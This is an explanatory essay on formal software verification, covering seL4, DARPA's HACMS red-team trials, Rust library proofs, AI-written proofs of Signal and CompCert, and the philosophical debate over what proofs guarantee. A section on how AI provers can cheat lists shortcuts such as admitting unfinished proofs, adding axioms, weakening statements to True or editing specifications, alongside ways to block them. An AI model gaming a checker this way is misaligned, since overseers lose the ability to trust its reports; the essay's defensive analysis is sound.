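Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof about it began in earnest. The proof uncovered 144 more. Most of these were ordinary slips, such as typing errors and missing input checks, and none meant that an algorithm was fundamentally wrong. The comparison somewhat understates what testing can find, since nobody had tested the kernel as thoroughly as a commercial product. The earlier proof, between the two specifications, led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which corrected errors in the design or algorithms.

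The C proof still assumed that the compiler was correct. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed that assumption for one version of the kernel on ARM processors. They compiled the C code with GCC, an unverified compiler, translated the resulting machine code into logic using a formal model of the processor, and used automatic solvers to show that each function matched its C original. A compiler error that changed the kernel's behaviour would have made this check fail. Other proofs from the same period show that, in a suitably configured system, the kernel stops programs from altering or reading data without permission. All of these proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware.

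### HACMS: an attack experiment

From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, the closest thing to an experiment on whether proofs keep attackers out. Its red team of professional hackers attacked the programme's vehicles before and after other teams rebuilt the vehicles' software.

At the start, the red team took control of an ordinary quadcopter with little trouble. The developers then rewrote its flight software, largely in a language designed to rule out memory errors. They proved, among other properties, that the new software ignores commands without valid authentication. The red team had six weeks and the full source code, and found no security flaws.

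The larger test involved Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Its rebuilt mission computer ran seL4, with Linux and other unverified software in separate compartments. In 2015, the red team was given full control of the compartment that handled the camera, an advantage few real attackers would start with. In six weeks it could crash that compartment but failed to break out of it or disrupt the flight software. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. Some subsystems were compromised, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

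Unlike most of the defect studies, HACMS had attackers try to break into the software both before and after the developers reworked it. However, the developers changed the architecture, the programming languages and the handling of messages at the same time as they added proofs, so the results support only the combined changes. A well-separated design without any proofs might have resisted some of the same attacks. Six weeks without a break-in is also weak evidence that the software would withstand an attacker with more time or better tools.

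### The Rust standard library

A more recent campaign covers far more code but proves much less about each part. The compiler for the programming language Rust rejects most memory errors, but Rust's standard library has about 7,500 functions marked "unsafe", where programmers must do some of the compiler's checks themselves. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open contest that began in November 2024, with financial rewards for proving that parts of the library avoid undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour is any action the language gives no meaning to, such as reading outside an array.

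In sixteen months, contributors wrote 725 proof harnesses by hand for Kani, the main tool. A harness calls a function with symbols that stand for every possible input, and Kani explores every path through the code. Since the library has 33,955 functions, the organisers also built a program that writes harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748 harnesses, and 11,970 of them passed. Most of the functions it skipped were generic, meaning they work for many types of data.

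About 85% of the 11,970 functions were ordinary safe ones. Another 622 were unsafe functions that passed without any stated preconditions, and Cook and colleagues treat those only as candidates for further review. Across the manual and automatic work, 989 functions met a formal contract, which is the strongest result from Kani. A different tool, VeriFast, supported deeper proofs, including one covering 19 linked-list functions for lists of any length.

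The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. It did find missing safety labels, incorrect comments and documentation, and, through random testing rather than proof, some wrong results from processor-specific operations. Cook and colleagues take the absence of new vulnerabilities as a sign that Rust's existing tests work well. They see the proofs as valuable mainly because they guarantee that certain errors cannot occur, whatever the input.

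That reading is reasonable for the verified functions, but not for the whole library. Developers had reported more than 74 soundness bugs in the library in the previous three years. Kani cannot detect data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination, or violations of Rust's rules on overlapping pointers. Neither concurrency challenge had an accepted solution. Strings, vectors and other heavily used parts were only partly covered or untouched. Any remaining vulnerabilities may well be in the code that was hardest to verify.

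### Where the labour went, and which software people chose

Before AI systems could write proofs, the proofs usually took far more work than the code. In seL4, the proof took about nine times as much work as the design and programming. Much of that work went into finding invariants strong enough to support the refinement, which nobody had needed to write down for testing.

Verifying changes also took a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a new kind of permission for replying to messages, the change affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year because the change disturbed invariants throughout the kernel. The Rust library has a new release every six weeks, and the number of handwritten contracts for it levelled off around October 2025, with most functions still unverified.

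Specification took less effort than proof. On Tokeneer, the system specification in Z took 12% of the effort and the design of the core, also partly in Z, took another 15%, while coding and proving the core took 29%. Reviewers could learn to read Z in a few days, although writing it well took longer. This helps explain why IBM and Praxis could specify large systems but left most of the proofs undone.

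Cook and colleagues cite a survey of 32 deployed verified systems, the largest of which had at most a few hundred thousand lines. The software chosen for complete proofs was usually small, changed slowly and supported many other programs, so one error could do great damage. People could also state exactly what it had to do. For example, a compiler must preserve the meaning of a program, and an electronic purse must not create money. By contrast, Praxis designed the CDIS user interface informally, and Linux remained unverified on Little Bird. The good results therefore come from software that was unusually well suited to proof. The payment gate is also well suited to proof, but most of the programs an AI agent would use to choose its purchases are not.

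## What changes when AI systems write the proofs?

AI systems can now do in weeks much of the proof work that took specialists years on seL4 and CompCert. People still have to decide what to prove and check that the AI system proved it rather than something easier.

### Propose, check, try again

An AI prover usually works in a loop. A language model proposes a proof, or a program together with its proof, and a proof assistant checks it. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, until the proof assistant accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

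Suppose a model is working on the Coq proof about the payment gate and, for a successful payment, offers the assumption H. Coq rejects the attempt with this message:

```
The term "H" has type "spent <= limit"
while it is expected to have type "spent + a <= limit".
```

The message contains both the fact the model supplied and the fact the goal requires, so the next attempt can use the result of the gate's test instead.

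A model in such a loop can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof. The failed attempts would use computing time but add no errors to the result, because the checker rejects them. Hindustan Times notes that the model makes statistical guesses while the checker applies fixed rules exactly, so having one computer check another is less circular than it sounds.

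The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a system that used this loop on 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The full system also had a specialised prover and a method for ranking partial proofs. A later analysis found that a version with only a language model and Lean's error messages could also prove all nine, but the hardest ones cost more.

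In mathematics, the statement is usually fixed in advance. When a proof about software fails, however, a model can change the proof, the code or the statement. Changing the proof is harmless, and changing the code is often right, since the failure may have revealed a bug. But a model that is free to change the statement can always succeed by choosing one that is easy to prove.

### Signal's encryption in machine code

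*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging apps Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The proofs are about the compiled library, in machine code for the 64-bit ARM processors (AArch64) used in most phones. They therefore don't depend on the compiler being correct, though they assume that a formal model of the AArch64 instructions is accurate.

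According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents began by writing Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how a Linux process works. People then worked with AI models to translate Signal's security goals into Lean. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed all of these specifications. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model then searched for proofs independently. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

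The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, of which about 1.2 million concern the mathematical argument for the protocol and 5.3 million concern the machine code. (The summary attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower total of over three million.) The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. That is about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but reading them once at ten seconds a line would still take 72 hours. The agents also audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again.

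The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. In the PQXDH handshake, two people agree on a secret, even if one of them is offline at the time. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing their keys as they exchange messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues list four properties:

| Property | What it means for users |
|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | Nobody else learns the secret that the two people agree on |
| Authentication | Each person is really communicating with the other, not with an impostor |
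| Forward secrecy | Someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a temporary break-in, later messages become private again |

These guarantees have conditions. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that Signal's own documentation distinguishes recovery after a break-in from cases where the attacker still has access to the secrets. The handshake is designed to keep messages secret even from a future quantum computer, but its authentication still depends on a classical cryptographic assumption.

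The proofs also represent the low-level cryptographic routines by contracts, which state what each routine should do, and assume that the routines fulfil them. They do not cover the Signal app, the phone or every possible configuration. Tom's Hardware adds that a proof of this kind probably would not reveal extra code put into the app to copy messages.

### A test with two old bugs

The project found no new vulnerabilities in the code it examined. This could mean the code is good, or that the specifications were too weak to exclude real flaws. To test the second possibility, the researchers took an isolated copy of the code and restored two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

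Other accounts describe a weaker result. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a Wired report that the system identified the flaws in older versions and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is weaker because a failure to find a proof may only reflect a poor search, while a proof of insecurity settles the question. If ETV Bharat's account is right, the specifications were strong enough to exclude both bugs. But the researchers already knew about these bugs, and two cases are too few to estimate how many unknown bugs the specifications would exclude.

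### Most of the effort went into specifications

DeepMind's figure of four weeks for the Signal work leaves out earlier verification by the Signal Foundation. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which draws on Wired, reports that this gave the team a head start. DeepMind did the work for free as a research project and has not disclosed what it cost. The figure therefore does not show how much time or money another company would need to verify a library nobody had studied before.

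People working on seL4 spent most of their time on the proofs. On the Signal project, agents did most of the proof work, and the researchers spent most of their effort on specifications, which no checker could approve for them. Tom's Hardware quotes them as writing that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also found that writing specifications for real code stress-tested the published research on the protocol.

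Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that he does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, since it would be taking exams it had written itself. He favours a middle course like that of his own project, in which models helped write the specifications and people reviewed them. How well this works depends on whether reviewers notice mistakes in the specifications that models draft.

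### Proofs about source code

A separate project, Signal Shot, also plans to use AI and Lean to verify Signal, but starts from the source code. It would translate the Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas, then prove that the translation meets its specification. Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation describe an early stage focused on the protocol itself, with abstract models of the protocol and the attacker and a list of security properties.

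Microsoft uses the same tool for SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, which it is rewriting in Rust. According to slides by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, Aeneas turns safe Rust code into Lean functions, and the team verifies the code as Microsoft's engineers write it, without requiring a special subset of Rust for verification. Such code is much harder to verify than a textbook algorithm. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that production cryptographic code rarely looks like the algorithm in the published standard, because programmers have added bit manipulations, carefully shaped loops and processor-specific instructions.

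The SymCrypt proofs are about source code, so anyone who relies on them has to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler. The Signal proofs are about machine code and need neither, but they apply to one compiled file, so a new compiler version or another type of processor would require more proof work. A proof about a Lean function also covers only the function's result, not how long it takes to compute, so it cannot rule out an attack that infers a key from the time a calculation takes.

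A participant in the online discussion *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* suggests that it would be simpler to write the software in Lean from the start, so that there is no translation from another language to trust. But this doesn't help with the large amount of existing software in C and Rust, and somebody would still have to trust Lean's compiler.

### A verified compiler moved to Lean in six weeks

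The most detailed account of the effort AI proof work takes concerns CompCert, the C compiler that Leroy and his colleagues verified in Coq. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert moved CompCert's core to Lean in about six weeks by directing many AI agents at once. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. They turned about 149,000 lines of Coq into 392,000 lines of Lean and completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations.

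The expert intervened 1,071 times, through messages and other actions, but gave technical direction only three times. Almost 89% of the interventions concerned workflow and coordination, such as starting new sessions or asking agents to finish the proofs in a particular file. The agents worked without this guidance until 471 proof obligations remained, when the expert stopped the automatic process and directed the rest file by file.

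The project recorded 83.5 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Almost all of these were input, mostly text that the agents had already read and the provider could reuse from a cache. The true total is higher, because about 3,000 of the agents' sessions recorded no usage. Reviewing and repairing the translated definitions and statements took about 59% of the recorded tokens, so here too, checking what to prove took more work than writing the proofs.

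The six weeks also exclude the years of work that Leroy and his colleagues put into the compiler and its proof, which the agents could consult throughout. The project therefore shows that AI can translate a very large proof between two proof assistants with little technical help. It is weaker evidence that AI could have verified a compiler from scratch in the same time.

The theorem covers the same part of compilation as CompCert's, starting after the compiler has read and analysed the C source and stopping before it prints the assembly code for other tools to process. Wang and colleagues reused CompCert's unverified code for these outer stages and added an unverified program to pass data between the old and new parts. They had no proof that the Lean version matches the Coq one, so they tested both on more than 18,800 programs, and the two produced identical intermediate code.

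### How an AI prover can cheat

A model that cannot find a proof can sometimes get a file accepted by other means. The file passes whether the model does this deliberately or by mistake. The table shows the usual shortcuts, applied to the payment gate.

| Shortcut | On the payment gate | How to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the proof unfinished | End it with Admitted in Coq or sorry in Lean | Reject any theorem that depends on an unfinished proof |
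| Add an axiom | Declare that spent + a ≤ limit for all numbers | Allow only a fixed list of standard axioms |
| Weaken the statement | Replace it with True, or add the condition limit < 0 | Compare it with an approved statement that the agent cannot edit |
| Change a definition | Redefine pay so that it refuses every request | Protect the approved definitions as well |
| Describe different code | Prove the theorem about a simplified copy of the gate | Generate the description from the deployed code with a trusted tool |

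The limit is a whole number that can't be negative, so the condition limit < 0 is never true. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any real gate, although its conclusion looks the same as before.

Some of these checks take only a few lines of code. *AutoAssumption (2026)* uses agents to search for new algorithms for machine-learning systems, and includes the agents' written instructions. Each agent has to confirm that its main theorem depends only on Lean's standard foundations and contains no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It then records a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits it. After at most five rounds of correction, the agent has to report any remaining errors, which gives it an acceptable way to stop if it has failed.

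The same instructions require every definition in the Lean file to correspond to a named part of the code. If an agent bases a definition on the description in a research paper instead, the theorem may be about a program that nobody runs. Simple checks for axioms and unfinished proofs would not detect this mismatch. The proofs about Signal avoid this problem because they concern the compiled library itself.

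CompCert4Lean used stricter checks. Its system added a proof to the project only if the theorem had exactly the agreed statement, all earlier definitions and proofs were unchanged, the whole project still compiled, and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A later audit traced the dependencies of 75,348 definitions and theorems and found no other axioms.

Comparing a proof with the agreed statement is useful only if that statement is right. When agents first translated CompCert's theorems into Lean, they reduced 1,091 of them to the statement True. Lean can prove True in a single step, and the files compiled without errors. Comparing later proofs with these statements would have preserved the mistake. Other agents found the mistake before the main work on the proofs began, when they compared the translations with the Coq originals. A project that starts from scratch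 has no originals, so people would have to check the statements against what they want the software to do.

Agents also made the opposite mistake. They left out two assumptions when translating a theorem about floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions, and this made the theorem false. An agent trying to prove it found a counterexample, which Lean checked, and the team restored the assumptions. Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to come to light because nobody can prove it, but a statement that is too weak can go unnoticed because it is easier to prove than the right one.

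Verifiers that are not proof assistants have similar loopholes. In SPARK, the language of the Tokeneer system, a programmer can write `pragma Assume` to make the prover accept a condition without proof. An agent told to remove every error could assume each condition it fails to prove. A text search can find these lines, and a company can block any change that contains one.

These checks do not protect against a fault in the kernel, and they work only if a program outside the agent's control runs them.

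### When the code or the prover changes

A proof applies to one version of the software, and a small change to seL4 required about a person-year of re-verification. If AI agents can do most of this work, more teams could maintain proofs for software they update often.

Wang and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-6 Astra to improve CompCert so that the programs it compiles would run faster. Any change to the compiler also required new proofs, so that the theorem about the whole compiler would still hold. The model had 24 hours of active work on the Lean version and another 24 on the Coq version. In both cases it found improvements and kept the theorem:

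| | Lean version | Coq version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in running time, 29 small test programs | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| Reduction in running time, ten larger test inputs | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Variants of the compiler that passed all proofs | 106 | 40 |

The reductions are relative to the original CompCert, so they include any differences between the two versions at the start. There was also only one trial of each. Wang and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the gap was due to Lean, the model's skill with it, how each project was organised or the choices the model happened to make. The model changed a verified compiler many times in a day without losing its main theorem, which is the most important result for maintenance.

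A proof can also stop working when nobody has changed the code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes SPARK code for copying data safely in memory, which he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but a newer version of the prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer complete some of them. He expected the repair to take several days of concentrated work, so he gave an AI agent the task, the code and his article about the original proof. He considers SPARK well suited to this because its annotations record much of the reasoning as well as the specification. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, so his account is not independent.

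How programmers divide up a proof influences how much of it a change affects. *SafeJIT (2026)* verifies a just-in-time compiler, a program that generates machine code while another program is running. The developers compiled each part that generates code as a separate function, so when one function changes, Lean mostly has to recheck only that function's proof. Even so, the proofs take about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, a ratio of about 75 to 1. The ratio for the first version was 45 to 1, and the proof grew fastest when the developers added optimisations to speed up the compiled code.

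Teams also need to notice when a proof no longer matches the code. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Amazon's cloud service automatically checks the proofs for its cryptographic libraries whenever the code changes. It also keeps machine-readable records of which parts it has verified. Without such records, users may assume a proof of one part covers the whole library.

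An agent that repairs proofs should not have permission to change the specification. If a programmer accidentally removes the payment gate's test against the limit, the old theorem becomes false, and the right response is to restore the test. An agent allowed to edit the theorem could instead add the assumption that every request is already within the limit, and all the checks would pass. The specification sometimes has to change, for example when the company decides to allow refunds, but a person should approve that change separately.

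### What outsiders can check

DeepMind has published its Lean development for Signal. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers on it, and experts can read the 26,000 trusted lines to look for mistakes. But outsiders have to rely on the researchers, who work for the company that built the system, for the claims that the work took four weeks and that most of the effort went into specifications.

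Claims to be first need similar care. ETV Bharat quotes Pushmeet Kohli and Chaudhuri as saying that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method. The technical paper claims, more precisely, that these are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Earlier projects had verified designs, individual cryptographic routines or smaller pieces of code.

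Some claims come with much less evidence. The Lean FRO slides quote Son Ho of Microsoft's SymCrypt team as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This is the team's account of its own work, and a reader would need to know how much code the team wrote and how complete its specifications were. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* advertises that the company's product solved 94% of 100 software verification tasks, compared with 69% for Harmonic's Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The seller published these scores, and they do not show how the prover would perform on a large program whose specification nobody has written yet.

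### Software that remains hard

The successful projects so far have started from a precise source. The agents that ported CompCert had a complete proof in another language, the SymCrypt team had published cryptographic standards, and the Signal team had detailed descriptions of the protocol and earlier verification work. Most business software has no such source, and its developers often decide what it should do only as they write it.

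Concurrent software is also hard to verify. OSS-Verify left it out, and the concurrency challenges in the Rust contest had no accepted solution. If two threads can interrupt each other after any instruction, a proof has to cover every order in which their instructions might run. AI can write more of the proof, but the proof still needs an accurate model of how the processor lets threads share memory.

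Verifying a whole application would be a further step. The Signal app includes screens, notifications, contact lists and backups, and runs on an operating system that nobody has fully verified. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Chaudhuri as saying there is "a long distance to go" before his team can do this for all the world's software. More computing power and better models would cover some of that distance. But for a contact list or a notification, somebody would first have to state exactly which behaviour counts as correct.

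## Can a mathematical proof say anything about a physical machine?

A proof is mathematical, while a computer is a physical object that can overheat or lose power. In the 1970s and 1980s, several critics argued that program verification is hopeless, or at least misleading, because of this difference or because of how people come to believe proofs. Some of their arguments have held up much better than others.

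### Belief as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a written proof alone does little to convince mathematicians of a theorem. The author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Readers who accept it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and errors come to light along the way. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was published eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology, exchanged proofs, and could not find the mistake in either.

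De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that program proofs don't get the scrutiny mathematicians give to proofs of theorems, because program proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the proof, so trusting the message would be blind faith. But they did not expect the message ever to appear for a real program, and pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system.

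That prediction was wrong, as CompCert and seL4 show. People can also have good reason to believe a proof without reading every line of it. Someone who relies on seL4's proof has to trust Isabelle's kernel, but so does everyone else who uses Isabelle, so many people have a reason to look for faults in it. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described still matters, but it now mainly concerns the checker, the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

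Some of their other points have held up better. They warned that a proof might not carry over to a program that differs by one line, and re-verifying even a small change to seL4 took a lot of work. They also described a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so that the eventual failure is massive. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A company would make the same mistake if it stopped checking the payment gate's total against its bank statements because the gate had a proof.

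### The model between the program and the world

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof can relate a program only to its designers' model of the world. That model leaves almost everything out, but the finished computer acts in the world itself. Nothing formal can relate the model to the world, because any more detailed description used for comparison would be another model.

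Smith's best-known example is a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported it as a large Soviet missile attack. A proof that the software matched its specification would not have prevented the alarm if the specification did not account for the moon.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) drew on Smith to separate the question of whether a program carries out a given algorithm from the question of whether the whole system does its job in the world. He thought that people had good models of computers but poor ones of users and surroundings, and wrote that many so-called bugs are situations the designers failed to anticipate. Suppose the bank charges a fee of 1 for each payment. The gate can then correctly count payments of 100 while the account loses more than that. The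 theorem about the gate is still true, but its model did not include the fee.

### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer went further. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, claimed that verification as a general and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". His argument can be set out like this:

1. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
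2. A program running on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects. People can learn how such a system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.
3. Program verification aims to guarantee by mathematical proof what a program will do when it runs.

Conclusion: program verification cannot achieve its aim.

The Coq theorem for the payment gate is about a function on whole numbers. Coq cannot prove that "this server will not pay out more than 100 today", because that is a claim about a physical machine.

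W. R. Bevier, M. K. Smith and W. D. Young summarised the argument in much the same way in a letter to the journal, and included Fetzer's further claim that people have little to gain and much to lose by pursuing guarantees they cannot have. Barwise reports that Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that supporters of verification endorsed the stated aim, openly or by implication.

### Did anyone claim certainty?

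Ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) denied any such aim in *Editorial Process Verification*. They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man and called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that he was attacking Hoare's account of verification, so his target was a straw man only if Hoare's position was one.

The evidence about Hoare's position is mixed. In 1969 he wrote that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise first quoted the sentence without those four words, and the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out the omission in a letter. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's objection applies if Hoare meant the physical surroundings. If he meant the description,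 his claim is sound but only as useful as the description is accurate. Dudley also noted that when Hoare later remarked that computers are mathematical machines, he went on to admit that the actual evidence was against such principles.

Other people had promised too much. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered De Millo and colleagues in *Letter to the Editor* in 1979. He later complained that they had framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic view that only its most naive supporters held, but he admitted there had been quite a few such supporters.

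Ardis and colleagues answer Fetzer's argument by rejecting his premise about the aim of verification. They also concede that nobody can have the guarantee he called impossible.

### Applied mathematics and conditional knowledge

Bevier, Smith and Young compared verification with physics. If one describes a computer down to its logic gates, the remaining gap is between a physical gate and the simple logical function it is supposed to compute. They thought this gap too small to matter, and said that anyone who denied a useful connection between the two would have to deny that physical science is possible. They saw the aim of verification as making highly accurate predictions about running programs.

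Barwise objected that Bevier, Smith and Young gave up too much by treating verification as a physical science. He considered it applied mathematics, whose theorems are about a model and correspond to facts about the machine to the extent that the model fits. He called the failure to distinguish the model from the machine the Fallacy of Identification. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) makes a similar point using Newton's laws, which fail for electrons and black holes but are accurate enough to land people on the moon. This reply concedes to Fetzer that proofs cannot give mathematical certainty about machines, but it undermines his further claim that there is little to gain from them, since calculations based on a model can still be useful, as they are when engineers calculate the stresses in a bridge.

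In his answer to the ten researchers, Fetzer accepted that verification can apply to physical systems, though not conclusively. He called this relative verification, to distinguish it from absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems.

Another reply is logical and challenges his first premise. A theorem in Wing's form, Environment ⇒ System, holds for any physical machine that fits the environment model, so proof does give some certainty about physical things. But only observation can show whether a particular machine fits the model.

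Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, offers a counterexample without any such condition. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that every program meets it, including one running on real hardware. For the gate, such a specification might be "each request is either paid or not paid". Strictly speaking, this refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program. But it does not help the company, because a specification that every possible behaviour satisfies cannot exclude overspending. A useful specification has to exclude something that a broken machine could do, so its proof must assume that the machine is not broken in that way.

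The journal's editor invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute in perspective. As Barwise describes their article, they thought supporters had oversold verification and that Fetzer had confused the reasons a program works with people's reasons for believing that it works. A proof is a reason for believing. It shows that certain kinds of error are impossible, but the claim that a program will execute correctly can only be falsified. Their view accepts Fetzer's conclusion about certainty but still gives engineers a reason to want a proof.

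### VIPER: a chip sold as verified

While the philosophers and computer scientists argued, a British microprocessor called VIPER was already on sale as a verified chip. Three engineers at the Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had designed it for uses where failure could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple so that others could reason about it formally. It had few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped if it detected an error in its own state.

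Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did the main proofs, using a proof assistant called HOL. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, set out exactly how far they went. The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail:

| Level | What it describes | What Cohn had proved |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | How each instruction changes the memory and the visible registers (small stores inside the processor) | This was the specification |
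| Major-state level | Each instruction as a series of events | It agrees with the top level |
| Block model | Units such as the instruction decoder and arithmetic unit, and the connections between them | What each instruction does in the model, but not that this agrees with the top level |
| Gate-level circuit | The logic gates | Nothing, because it was outside the project |

The completed proof did not establish that VIPER could add, because the top level and the major-state level used the same formula for the arithmetic unit. Cohn wrote that this result alone would not justify calling the chip verified. The block model did include arithmetic, but the final comparison was left unfinished for practical reasons. The work also assumed that nobody reset the chip in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out never triggered. The models omitted electrical effects and timing problems, where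 Cohn thought unsuspected errors were especially likely.

Cohn's account also illustrates Smith's point in practice. The verification exposed minor errors in the two upper levels, but the manufactured chips did not seem to have them. The chips were already in production when work on the major-state level began, and the manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when she translated the block diagram into logic. She derived plausible results from the faulty description and discovered the error only late in the proof, during an unsystematic inspection. HOL could not have detected the error, because her steps followed correctly from the wrong description.

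Cohn concluded that logical reasoning applies to neither a chip nor a designer's intention. Verification compares a model of the chip with a model of the intention, and nobody can prove that either model matches what it represents. She wanted anyone who called a device verified to state at which level and under which assumptions, but she did not want to discredit verification itself. Fetzer praised her paper, although she had rejected his analysis elsewhere. Paulson, who has little patience with Fetzer, praises it too.

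The distinction soon led to a lawsuit. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had published development tools for VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented what had been proved. Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no court decided how much proof a seller needs before calling a chip verified.

### From encryption to friendly AI

Luke Muehlhauser made a related argument about AI in his 2013 essay *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. At the time, he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI calls an advanced AI "friendly" if it reliably benefits people.

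His opening example is an encryption method that Michael Rabin published in 1979. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large public number, which is the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that decrypting messages is as hard as finding those primes. The proof is correct, but it does not protect the owner of the primes from an attacker who can get messages of their choice decrypted.

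For example, suppose n is 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, divides by 77, and submits the remainder, 23, for decryption. The numbers 10, 32, 45 and 67 are the only ones below 77 whose squares leave that remainder. If the owner's machine returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. If the machine returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries another number.

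Muehlhauser thought proofs could still justify more confidence in an AI's safety than other methods, and that developers should want this for a system whose failure could be catastrophic. But "provably friendly" would still mean friendly under the proof's assumptions, and for an AI that acts throughout the world, those assumptions would have to cover far more than an attacker's access to a decryption machine.

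### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Fetzer's argument establishes that no proof can give an unconditional guarantee of anything useful about a running machine. It does not establish that the conditional guarantee is worth little, and a simple inequality shows why. If payments exceed the limit, then either the environment model was wrong or the checker accepted an invalid proof. Therefore:

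```
chance of overspending  ≤  chance that the environment model is wrong
                           + chance that the proof is invalid
```

Suppose the company estimates that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in some relevant way over a year, and that the proof has a 1 in a million chance of being invalid. The chance of overspending is then at most about 1 in 1,000, and it may be lower because a wrong assumption need not lead to overspending. Without a proof, the company would have to add the chance of an error in the gate's code. If the account is overdrawn even though the proof is valid, investigators know that an assumption was false and can work through the list of assumptions.

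But the figure of 1 in 1,000 has to come from outside the proof, so Paulson holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. He asked Gerwin Klein what the seL4 team still tests. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that nobody has verified, running times, and whether the kernel's interface does what people meant it to do.

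Tests have limits of their own, because software does not behave like most physical objects. Paulson points out that an experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill. A computer is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof can rule out such a failure in the program, but only if the model of the program's environment includes the condition that triggers it.

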